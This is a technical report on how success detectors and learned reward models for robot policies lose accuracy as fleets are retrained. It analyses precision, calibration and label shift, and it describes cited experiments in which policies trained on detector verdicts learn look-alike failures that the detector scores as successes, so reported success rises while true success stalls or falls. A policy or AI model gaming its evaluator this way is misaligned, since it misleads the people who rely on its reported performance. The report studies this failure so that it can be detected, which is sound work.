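# How success detectors lose accuracy as robot fleets are retrained, and when to retrain them

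## What does a success detector do in a fleet, and what does it mean for it to drift?

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share one control program, often across several sites. In the fleets this report covers, that program is a policy, a learned program that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint positions) and an instruction into actions. Engineers usually train the first policy on recordings of people steering the robots by hand. This policy works some of the time, and practice can improve it. The robots attempt the task, the attempts are sorted into successes and failures, and the engineers retrain the policy on the sorted attempts. Each recorded attempt is called an episode, and a success detector is a model or program that uses the recorded data to sort episodes into successes and failures.

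Sorting the episodes is the hard part. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), loops of this kind have worked best where success is easy to detect, as in grasping, where a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding the object. For other tasks, people or learned models have to supply the labels. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained shared policies on up to 96 robots, still used human operators to label the episodes. But labelling work grows with the fleet, so an automatic detector is attractive.

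### One round, with a can and a basket

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a practice loop in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, where the task was to put a can of soup in a basket. Each pass through the loop is a round. A physical fleet would follow the same steps but spread the attempts over many robots.

1. The current policy attempts the task from 300 new starting conditions.
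2. The detector, a small image classifier, takes the final camera frames of each episode and labels it a success or a failure.
3. The researchers drop the episodes labelled as failures and train the policy further on the rest, so that it imitates what it did in them.
4. The old and the new policy both run from up to 300 further starting conditions. The detector labels these episodes too, and a statistical test on the labels settles whether the new policy goes into service or the loop rolls back to the old one.

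The first soup policy succeeded in about 66% of attempts, according to the simulator's check. At that rate, 300 attempts yield roughly 200 successes and 100 failures. A perfect detector would accept only the 200 successes for training. A detector that wrongly accepts a third of the failures would add about 33 failed episodes, and the policy would learn to imitate those as well.

In a bad round, a success detector can realistically accept a third of failures. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier had accepted 65 of 196 failures in one such round. In the examples they show, the gripper still held the can at the near edge of the basket when the episode ended, and the final frames differed from those of a success by a few pixels. A look-alike failure is one that is hardly distinguishable from a success in the detector's sensor data.

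### Three jobs for one verdict

In the soup loop, step 3 uses the detector's verdicts to select training episodes, and step 4 uses them to check whether the new policy is better.

The third job is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which the policy tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on physical robots, describes the simplest version, in which a classifier estimates the probability that the task is complete and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. Training then pushes the policy directly towards whatever raises the classifier's output.

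*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) lists the same three uses and adds a fourth, telling a robot when to try again. It also notes that a wrong verdict leads to a noisy reward, a misleading evaluation, or a failed episode that stays in the training data, depending on how the detector is used.

One detector often does several of these jobs, and then the evidence that a policy has improved comes from the same source as the policy's training signal. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, separate the two in their formal account of self-improving robots. Their verifier belongs to the improvement procedure and keeps or rejects each change. Their independent evaluator is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that the procedure cannot read, train on or modify. A sealed evaluation tests a new policy while keeping the test conditions and results hidden from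 the training process. An outside label is an outcome label from any source other than the detector, such as a person, a dedicated sensor or a simulator's success check.

### The main kinds of detector

The oldest kind of success detector is a scripted check, a rule written in code. In an example from *AnyTask* (2025), a framework that generates simulated tasks, the check for "pick up an apple" tests whether the gripper is grasping the apple and whether the apple is above a set height. Such a check needs no training, but it does need the apple's position, which a simulator provides directly and a physical robot has to estimate.

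A success detector can also be a script that checks the robot's own joint data, without a camera. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, applied one to a simulated two-armed robot and kept only the episodes it flagged as successes. Of 500 flagged cube transfers, 238 had failed, as had 159 of 500 flagged peg insertions. Bedi provoked the failures by shifting objects and varying friction, so these shares don't indicate how common the error is in the field. The failures the script missed were mostly cubes that ended up in the wrong place and pegs that never seated.

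Small image classifiers are neural networks that engineers train for a single task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a typical recipe. An operator steers the robot through the task for about five minutes, which yields around 200 examples of the finished state and 1,000 of other states. The network learns to tell the two apart from wrist or side camera images, usually with over 95% accuracy on evaluation data. The operator can collect more examples to correct errors that turn up, but otherwise the network has seen only the outcomes the operator happened to produce.

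Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text and can answer questions about pictures, so one detector built on such a model can cover many tasks. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) the model Flamingo to answer yes-or-no questions about eight-frame clips, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" The correct answers came from human raters, who had marked the point in each recording at which the task succeeded.

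A current example is the detector in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), trained on 52,598 episode records. It takes the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. It then turns the model's scores for the answers "true" and "false" into a probability of success.

If the detector outputs a probability, the engineers can choose the threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model on 16-frame clips. Its plain yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, so the researchers counted an episode as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. A higher threshold accepts fewer failures but rejects more real successes.

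Failures to train on are scarce because people mostly record demonstrations that work. *RoboReward* (2026) creates failures by cutting successful recordings short and by pairing recordings with instructions they do not fulfil. *TOPReward* (2026) skips robot-specific training and computes a score from an off-the-shelf model's token probabilities. On 279 episodes, the best version reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.965, which means that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 96% of the time. This measures how well the scores rank episodes, but does not determine where to set the threshold for success.

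The last kind estimates progress. It is a reward model, meaning a learned model that gives a graded score, and a threshold turns it into a success detector. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a model on demonstrations to predict how many time steps remain until the robot reaches its goal. The training answers come from counting the steps between a frame and the moment in the recording when the robot got there. Write $d(o,g)$ for the expected number of steps to goal $g$ given observation $o$. The episode counts as a success once $d(o,g)$ falls to a very small number, and the reward for an action is

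$$r = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

the number of steps by which the action brought the goal closer. If the robot drops a peg on its way to the socket, $d$ jumps up and the reward turns negative. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model on a separate success-or-failure question. While their robots practised, a frozen copy of the model supplied both the rewards and the verdicts.

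### Four measures from one table

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 episodes and a person checks every one. The counts below are invented, except that the share of failures the detector accepts, one third, comes from the bad soup round.

| | Detector: success | Detector: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Really failed | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Total | 924 | 76 | 1,000 |

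- The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the detector labels as successes: 891/900, or 0.99.
- The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it labels as successes: 33/100, or 0.33.
- Precision is the share of episodes labelled as successes that really are successes: 891/924, or about 0.96.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is (891 + 67)/1,000, or 95.8%, even though the detector misses one failure in three. Failures make up only a tenth of the episodes, so errors on them have little effect on overall accuracy. A program that labelled every episode a success would be 90% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 1. Readers can therefore infer little about the false-positive rate from an accuracy "above 95%" unless they also know the mix of successes and failures.

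Navasardyan and colleagues use balanced accuracy for this reason. It is the average of the share of successes labelled correctly and the share of failures labelled correctly. The detector in the table scores 0.83, and the program that accepts everything scores 0.50, the same as random guessing. Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds, so it can change even when both error rates stay the same.

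A detector is well calibrated if the probabilities behind its labels match how often episodes succeed, so that about 90% of the episodes it scores at 0.9 are successes. If the 924 accepted episodes in the table had an average score of 0.99, the detector would be overconfident, since only 96% of them succeeded. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups episodes by score and averages the gap between mean score and observed success rate across the groups, weighting each group by its size. Chen measured an error of 0.032 for RoboJev on new episodes from a robot model that was in its training data and 0.148 on episodes from other laboratories and robots. A score of 0.9 from the same detector can therefore correspond to different success rates in different settings, and a threshold that suits one setting may not suit another.

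### Drift

Detector drift is a change in a detector's error rates or calibration from round to round. A frozen detector, which nobody alters after the loop begins, can drift as much as any other.

A false-positive rate is an average over the failures of one particular policy, so it can change when the policy is retrained even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier always rejects a can on the floor and always accepts a can held at the basket's edge. If the first policy drops the can in nine failures out of ten and holds it at the edge in the tenth, the false-positive rate is 0.1. If retraining stops the drops and leaves only the failures at the edge, the rate rises to 1. Huang and colleagues saw something similar. They ran a copy of the classifier from before the loop on two of the look-alike failures, and it scored them 0.96 and 0.95, so the classifier had this weakness from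 the start, before a later policy produced the failures that revealed it.

Physical changes can also cause drift, such as a moved camera, a worn gripper or different lighting. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice while a small robot arm learned to push candy. By the end, the original classifier's agreement with human confirmations of success had fallen to about 46%, while a classifier they kept updating was at about 96%. Agreement here is a form of balanced accuracy, so 46% is no better than guessing. The measure is rough because it counts every frame the operator did not confirm as a failure, and some of those may have been real successes. The policy was also learning during the run, which may have contributed to the decline, though the drops came at the scene changes.

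Simulation gives cleaner evidence of drift that comes from the policy, because simulated cameras and grippers do not age. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write programs to recognise recurring kinds of failure. The programs correctly classified 94% to 97% of failures, depending on the benchmark, for the policy they were written for. After that policy was retrained once, the unchanged programs correctly classified 54% to 72% of the new policy's failures. These figures are not false-positive rates, because the programs distinguish between kinds of failure rather than between failure and success, but they do suggest how far a policy's failures can shift in one round of retraining.

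From here on, this report covers drift caused by changes in the policy. Somebody may notice and record that a camera has moved. But the loop exists to retrain the policy, so every round can cause drift, and nothing in the log distinguishes the rounds that did from those that didn't.

It is also quiet, because of the direction in which it moves the reported numbers. If the policy's true success rate is $s$, the detector reports

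$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot s + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - s),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the table the true rate is 90% and the reported rate 92.4%. Now suppose the next policy is worse and succeeds only 80% of the time, but most of its failures are look-alikes, so that the false-positive rate climbs to 0.80. The reported rate becomes 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 95.2%. The team sees a gain of almost three points where the policy has lost ten. Reversals like this were uncommon in the manipulation experiments of Huang and colleagues, but they did occur: in 5 of 90 rounds the classifier reported a gain and the simulator's own check found a loss.

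Wrongly rejected successes are easier to catch than wrongly accepted failures. A detector that begins to reject real successes lowers the reported success rate, and a team whose robots seem to be getting worse will probably check the recordings. A wrongly accepted failure gives the team no reason to check, and it enters the next training set as a positive example, as Bedi describes. Vision-language models may be especially prone to accepting failures, since Navasardyan and colleagues found that ambiguous evidence tends to bias the models' verdicts towards success.

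## Why does a better policy change the detector's precision?

Failures that the detector wrongly accepts end up in the next training set, and the harm they do there depends on their share of the accepted episodes, which is one minus the precision. A better policy fails less often, which raises precision because the detector has fewer failures to wrongly accept. But the remaining failures may be harder to recognise, which would lower precision.

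### Precision when the error rates stay fixed

Write $s$ for the policy's true success rate, as before, and $t$ and $f$ for the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. The reported success rate is then $s\,t + (1-s)\,f$, and only the first term consists of real successes. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}.$$

Suppose $t$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.05. A policy that succeeds half the time produces 500 successes and 500 failures per 1,000 episodes. The detector accepts 475 of the successes and 25 of the failures, so precision is 475/500, or 0.95. If the policy improves to a success rate of 0.8, the same detector accepts 760 successes and 10 failures, and precision rises to 0.987.

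Doctors know this effect from diagnostic tests, where precision goes by the name of positive predictive value. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, a positive result is more trustworthy the more common the disease is. Statisticians call the general case label shift: the proportions of the labels change, but the examples under each label look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, write it as

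$$q(y) \neq p(y), \qquad q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y),$$

where $x$ is what the classifier sees, $y$ is the true label, and $p$ and $q$ are the old and new distributions. For a robot fleet, this would mean that the new policy fails less often but in the same ways and in the same proportions, and that its successes also look the same. Then $t$ and $f$ stay where they were, and a better policy can only raise precision.

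### When precision falls

The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{t}{f}.$$

The left side is the number of real successes per failure among the accepted episodes. The right side is the policy's success odds, $s/(1-s)$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, $t/f$. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes the same calculation for medical tests. Precision falls from one round to the next exactly when $f/t$ grows by a larger factor than $s/(1-s)$.

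When the policy's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds of success quadruple. If $t$ stays at 0.95, $f$ would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.20 to bring precision back down to 0.95. After a smaller improvement, a much smaller rise in $f$ is enough to cancel the gain in precision. For example, the odds grow by only 14% when the success rate goes from 0.80 to 0.82, so a 20% rise in $f$, from 0.05 to 0.06, lowers precision slightly.

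The soup experiments give an idea of how much $f$ can change. Huang and colleagues found a true-positive rate of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 0.11 across all their recorded episodes, but the false-positive rate was 0.33 in the bad round. When $f$ triples, the odds of success also have to triple to keep precision the same. A policy that starts at 66% success would have to reach about 85%.

### An unchanged detector and a changing mix of failures

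In the earlier example of dropped cans and cans held at the basket's edge, the false-positive rate rose because the mix of failures changed. For any number of kinds of failure, or failure modes, the rate is

$$f = \sum_m w_m\, a_m.$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of failures that belong to mode $m$, and $a_m$ is the share of mode-$m$ failures that the detector accepts. Retraining the policy changes the $w_m$ even if every $a_m$ stays the same.

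Suppose a hypothetical detector accepts 95% of successes, 1% of missed grasps and 60% of look-alike failures. Missed grasps are easy to spot because the object is still on the work surface. The table shows the detector's results for the starting policy and for two policies that later rounds might produce.

| Policy | Success rate | Missed grasps | Look-alikes | $f$ | Accepted failures per 1,000 episodes | Precision |
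|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.04 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Grasping fixed | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.31 | 15 | 0.98 |
| Some misses became look-alikes | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.36 | 73 | 0.91 |

When retraining fixes the grasping, $f$ rises almost eightfold, yet precision improves. Look-alikes still occur 25 times per 1,000 episodes. They now make up half of all failures only because most of the missed grasps are gone.

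In the last row, retraining has removed 395 missed grasps per 1,000 episodes, but only 300 of those episodes became successes. In the other 95, the robot now grasps the object but then fails in a way that looks like success. The false-positive rate is not much higher than in the row above, but accepted failures have nearly quadrupled since round 0 and precision has dropped to 0.91. The break-even point at this success rate is about 50 look-alikes per 1,000 episodes, twice the original number.

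So the false-positive rate can rise without precision falling. If $t$ stays the same, a better policy lowers precision only if accepted failures become more common among *all* episodes. Whether that happens depends on what the policy does in place of its old mistakes. Training on the detector's verdicts can push the policy towards look-alikes, as the next section explains.

A high $f$ can still do harm when precision is fine. Suppose the robot uses the detector to decide when to try again. Once grasping is fixed, the robot fails 50 times in 1,000 episodes, and the detector misses about 15 of those failures, so the robot doesn't retry them. The relevant number for this use is the $f$ of 0.31, even though precision is 0.98.

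### The same pattern in measured data

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of mixture in Robometer, a published reward model for robots. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The paper separated wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened a different drawer, from all other failures. Over all the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's area under the ROC curve was 0.850. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

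The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is. It looks good because only about 17% of the starting policy's failures were wrong-object failures. If half had been wrong-object failures, the same model would have scored about 0.73.

The success test in Robometer's published training recipe accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes on a related set of drawer episodes, so $t/f$ is below one for this failure mode. If a policy's only remaining failures were wrong-object failures, an accepted episode would be less likely to be a success than an episode picked at random.

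Language models provide a clear case of the false-positive rate and precision rising together. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models check each other's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weaker model and 83% of those from a stronger one. The weaker models tended to make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

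Yet the stronger model's accepted answers can be correct more often. In a test with GPT-4o as the checker, answers from the larger of two Gemma models were correct 10.3 percentage points more often than those from the smaller one. Checking narrowed the gap to 2.5 points among accepted answers, still in the larger model's favour. These experiments, though, compare different models rather than following one model through training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers for language models, note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

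Medicine has a longer record of this problem. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that a test's false alarms depend on which other conditions the patients without the disease have. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this variation the spectrum effect. They give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection that is 97% accurate on both infected and uninfected people when researchers compare clear-cut hospital cases with orthopaedic patients. If one patient in ten is infected, those rates imply that 78% of positive results are correct. But in the general population the test detects only 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people, so at the same infection rate only 50% of positive results are correct. Adjusting for how common the disease is therefore corrects only part of the error. A success detector's false alarms similarly depend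 on how the robot fails, so a detector validated on obvious failures staged by an operator has the same weakness.

The false positive rate can rise even if the failures don't fall into separate modes. Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a disease defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, that the test measures with some error. As the average moved towards the threshold and the disease became more common, a larger share of the healthy people were borderline, and the false positive rate rose. A robot whose aim improves would show the same trend, because its remaining misses are closer to the target. Precision still rises in this simple model, because any given reading is now more likely to come from a real success.

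*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) makes a related distinction for cervical smear tests. It calls a difference in error rates between groups of patients a spectrum effect. It uses the term spectrum bias only when the likelihood ratio also differs, because a positive result then changes the odds by a different amount in each group.

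### What happens to a score of 0.7

A change of policy also affects calibration. Suppose a detector is well calibrated at a success rate of 0.5. If only the success rate changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction, which Podkopaev and Ramdas state for any number of classes. With two outcomes, the odds implied by the old score $p$ are multiplied by the change in the success odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s'/(1-s')}{s/(1-s)}.$$

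A score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the policy's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its odds of success rise from 1 to 4. Multiplying the score's odds by four gives 9.33, which is a corrected score of 0.90. Without the correction, the detector is underconfident. A team that wants to keep every episode with at least an 80% chance of success could lower the threshold on the raw score from 0.8 to 0.5.

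The correction needs scores that are well calibrated to begin with, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident. It also needs the new success rate, which the team does not know. If $r$ is the success rate that the detector reports, the team can estimate the true one from the old error rates:

$$s' = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

This works well under label shift, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), because error rates measured earlier are still good estimates.

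Both steps go wrong when the failures themselves change. If the invented detector gives a score of 0.7 to 50 of the 1,000 episodes in round 0, and 35 of those are successes and 15 are look-alikes, the score is well calibrated. Under the policy with 80% successes and 12% look-alikes, if each kind of episode has the same distribution of scores as before, 56 successes and 72 look-alikes receive a score of 0.7, so only 44% of these episodes succeeded. The uncorrected score is already too high, and the correction raises it to 0.90 or more.

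The estimated success rate is also wrong. The detector reports 83% successes, and the estimate using round 0 error rates is 87%, but the true rate is 80%. The team would then make an even larger upward correction to the scores.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) defines conditional shift as a change in the examples under each label while the proportions of the labels stay the same. Retraining a policy will often change both the examples and the proportions. The team then can't correct the detector's scores from the success rate alone and needs outcome labels for some of the new policy's episodes.

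### Successes that the detector doesn't recognise

So far the true-positive rate has stayed at 0.95. But a policy can also find new ways to succeed, and a detector may reject them because they look unfamiliar. For example, a robot that used to lower the can into the basket might learn to tip it over the rim, so the can ends up on its side.

If the final image clearly shows the can in the basket, the episode is a success whichever policy produced it. A new policy can therefore change how often each input appears without changing the probability of success for a given input. This is called covariate shift, where $q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. It would not affect a perfect detector, but a real one can do worse, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, because it may handle the new inputs badly.

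Look-alikes are a different problem because the probability of success for a given input does change. In the calibration example, the share of successes among episodes with the same score fell from 70% to 44%. Labelled examples can teach a detector to recognise a can lying on its side. They can also correct the score for a look-alike, but if the camera doesn't show the difference between success and failure, the detector needs another sensor or viewpoint to tell them apart.

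Some detectors are especially likely to reject new strategies. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), progress-based reward models estimate how far the robot has advanced along a nominal successful trajectory, so a different route to the same result may well score low. Strict rules can have the same effect. Luo and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever the robot moved an object the instruction didn't name. The rule failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward.

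These losses barely change precision. Suppose 30% of a policy's successes use a new strategy, and the detector accepts only 20% of those but 95% of the familiar ones. The overall true-positive rate falls to 0.725. At a success rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, precision is still 0.983, compared with 0.987 when all successes are familiar. But the new strategy makes up only 8% of the accepted successes, so it will be underrepresented in the training data for a policy that learns by imitating them.

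The team may even discard the new policy before the round ends. Suppose the old policy succeeded 70% of the time using only methods familiar to the detector. The detector would report 68%. The new policy succeeds 80% of the time, but the detector reports 59%. The team sees a nine-point drop instead of a ten-point gain and rolls back to the old policy.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of rejecting real improvements in a simulated driving loop. The learned critic that judged the loop's policies approved only one of 11 real improvements. The driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.649 when the critic was used to approve policies, but reached 0.674 when an independent evaluation was used instead. The study did not trace the critic's errors to unfamiliar strategies.

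In reinforcement learning, a policy can sometimes work around a detector that rejects good attempts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers in a common format. The models first unlearned the format and then improved almost as if the checker had been correct, so the main effect was a delay. The models could write the same answer another way, but a robot may have no alternative if the rejected strategy is the only one that works for a particular object.

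False rejections also make some attempts useless for training. *TinyV* (2025) explains that many reinforcement-learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and get no training signal if all of them receive the same verdict. If only one attempt in eight succeeds and the checker rejects it, all eight count as failures and provide no signal. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting such errors in the TinyV experiments raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

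Wrongful rejections tend to fall on the hardest tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in language-model tests by Zhou and colleagues, checkers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The checkers often worked out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems it was more likely to be wrong. Robot detectors work differently, so the figures may not apply to them. But when a robot rarely succeeds at a task, the detector also has few successes to learn from, and each one it rejects is a larger share of those the policy could have learned from.

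## Does training on the detector's verdicts make its mistakes more common?

It can, although filtering alone often makes the mistakes less common. If a detector is more likely to accept a real success than a failure that looks like one, each round of filtering leaves fewer of these look-alikes per success. Look-alikes can still become more common in situations where the policy has no successes to imitate. Reinforcement learning can increase them faster, because it trains the policy to get high scores.

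### What one round of filtering does

In the simplest loop, the engineers keep the accepted episodes and the new policy imitates them exactly, so each outcome becomes as common as it was among the accepted episodes. Let $p_m$ be the share of all episodes that belong to failure mode $m$, and let $s$, $t$ and $a_m$ be the success rate, the true-positive rate and the mode's acceptance rate, as before. With a prime for the new policy,

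$$\frac{p'_m}{s'} = \frac{p_m}{s}\cdot\frac{a_m}{t}.$$

The invented detector from the grasping example accepts 95% of successes and 60% of look-alikes, so each round multiplies the ratio of look-alikes to successes by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. After four rounds, the ratio is about a sixth of its starting value. Missed grasps, which the detector accepts 1% of the time, almost vanish after one round.

A mode can shrink relative to successes and still become more common overall, because its share of all episodes grows whenever the detector accepts it more often than the average episode. The first policy in that example had 50% successes and 2.5% look-alikes, and the detector accepted 49% of its episodes. One round of filtering raised the share of look-alikes to 3.0%, because they replaced some of the missed grasps. The detector then accepted 93% of all episodes, so the share fell to 2.0% in the next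 round and 1.2% in the round after that.

This decline depends on $a_m$ being smaller than $t$, which isn't true of the success test in Robometer's training recipe. A team that filtered drawer episodes with that test would get about 22% more wrong-drawer episodes per success every round.

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts look-alikes at random. In practice, its choice usually depends on a visible feature, such as how high the gripper holds the can. A policy that imitates the accepted look-alikes will also learn that feature. In the extreme case, a frozen detector accepts every attempt the new policy makes, so filtering removes nothing and the number of look-alikes per success stays at 63% of its original value.

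Filtering can improve a policy even when the detector makes many mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that in the manipulation runs where the classifier also chose which policies to keep, the final policies succeeded an average of 21 percentage points more often than the starting ones. On new starting states, the gain was only 2 points.

### Where the policy cannot yet succeed

A policy doesn't control where the can stands at the start of an episode. If the can sometimes starts in a far corner, it will start there just as often for the next policy, even if the detector accepted few episodes from that corner. An outcome can therefore become more common only by replacing other outcomes from the same starting condition.

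Suppose the policy never succeeds from the far corner, producing look-alikes in 10% of attempts and missed grasps in the other 90%. Out of 100 attempts, the detector accepts an average of 6 look-alikes and 0.9 missed grasps. A policy that imitates the accepted episodes will produce look-alikes in 6/6.9, or 87%, of its attempts from that corner. A second round raises the figure above 99%. The detector accepts successes at a higher rate than failures, but this makes no difference here because the policy never succeeds from that corner.

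The table shows the effect on a fleet that starts 800 of its 1,000 episodes in easy conditions, where it always succeeds, and 200 in the far corner.

| | First policy | After one filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 800 | 800 |
| Look-alikes | 20 | 174 |
| Missed grasps | 180 | 26 |
| Success rate the detector reports | 77% | 86% |
| False-positive rate | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.88 |

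The true success rate is 80% in both columns, but the team sees a gain of nine points. Precision looked excellent when the team selected the training data, because the detector had accepted only 14 failures alongside 760 successes.

A real network won't learn each starting condition separately. It may apply what it learns from the 760 successes to the far corner and begin to succeed there, so the training data from that corner would include real successes as well as look-alikes. The danger is greatest when the hard cases differ so much from the easy ones that little of this learning carries over.

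### The counterpart for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the detector's score as well as its yes-or-no verdict. Many versions also penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. They look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $r(\tau)$ is its reward and $\pi_0$ is the old policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution of episodes has moved from the old one. This problem has an exact solution, which Luo and colleagues use to predict how a policy will change:

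$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Training reweights each episode by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises departures from the old policy, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If one episode scores 0.5 higher than another, training at $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies its frequency relative to the other by 2.7, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies it by 148.

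Filtering is the limit of this rule as $\beta$ approaches zero, if the reward is 1 for an accepted episode and 0 for a rejected one. In the limit, the rejected episodes disappear and the accepted ones keep their relative frequencies. SERL uses the logarithm of the detector's probability $p$ as the reward. If the detector scores only the end of an episode, this reward gives the episode a weight of $p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1/4$ the weight is $p^4$, the same as after four rounds of filtering by a detector that accepts the episode with probability $p$.

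Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is higher than the mean over all the episodes it can replace. A failure can therefore spread even if it scores lower than successes. If most of the old policy's episodes are obvious failures with low scores, successes and failures that look like successes will both score above the mean, and both will become more common. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a type of failure that gets those scores can displace successes.

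### Training against a frozen reward model

Luo and colleagues tested these predictions on the middle-drawer task. The simulator counted a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and produced wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

Each training run used 40 batches of 126 episodes. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded, based on eight camera frames. Comparison runs instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers then tested every policy from the same 512 starting seeds.

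| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, five runs | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True completion, five runs | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs, so a team that tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in failures. After three more runs with each reward, Robometer training still produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than training on true completion.

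The starting policy's scores explain the result. Robometer gave successes a mean score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, both far above the mean of 0.32 over all episodes. Its overall area under the ROC curve was good and did not reveal this problem. Reweighting the starting policy's episodes with the exponential rule gave a predicted rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the average rise over all eight runs was 10.2 points. The rule can't account for new behaviours that training creates, because it only shifts weight between existing ones.

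In another set of runs, on a different cabinet layout, the researchers compared episodes from the same seeds before and after training. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from episodes that had previously failed in other, more obvious ways. Of those earlier failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, both of which the detector scored well. Only 45 episodes went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 went from wrong-object failure to success.

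Stronger optimisation reversed the gain in success. In a restricted set-up, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered an otherwise unchanged policy. In one such run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same method reached 54 successes when trained on the true completion signal.

Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, caused the same problem as training on Robometer. It raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a similar failure on a physical arm. A smaller RoboReward model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the error. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with that model and to 85% with Robometer, although Robometer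 had the same weakness on the drawers.

### Predictions made before training

The exponential rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. In this task, stacking the decoy can become more common only if the detector scores it higher than stacking the target.

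Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, even when it was the wrong cube. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong stacks would become more common with a near-red decoy in that position. They predicted no increase if the two cubes swapped places, or in a third arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in each of the other two.

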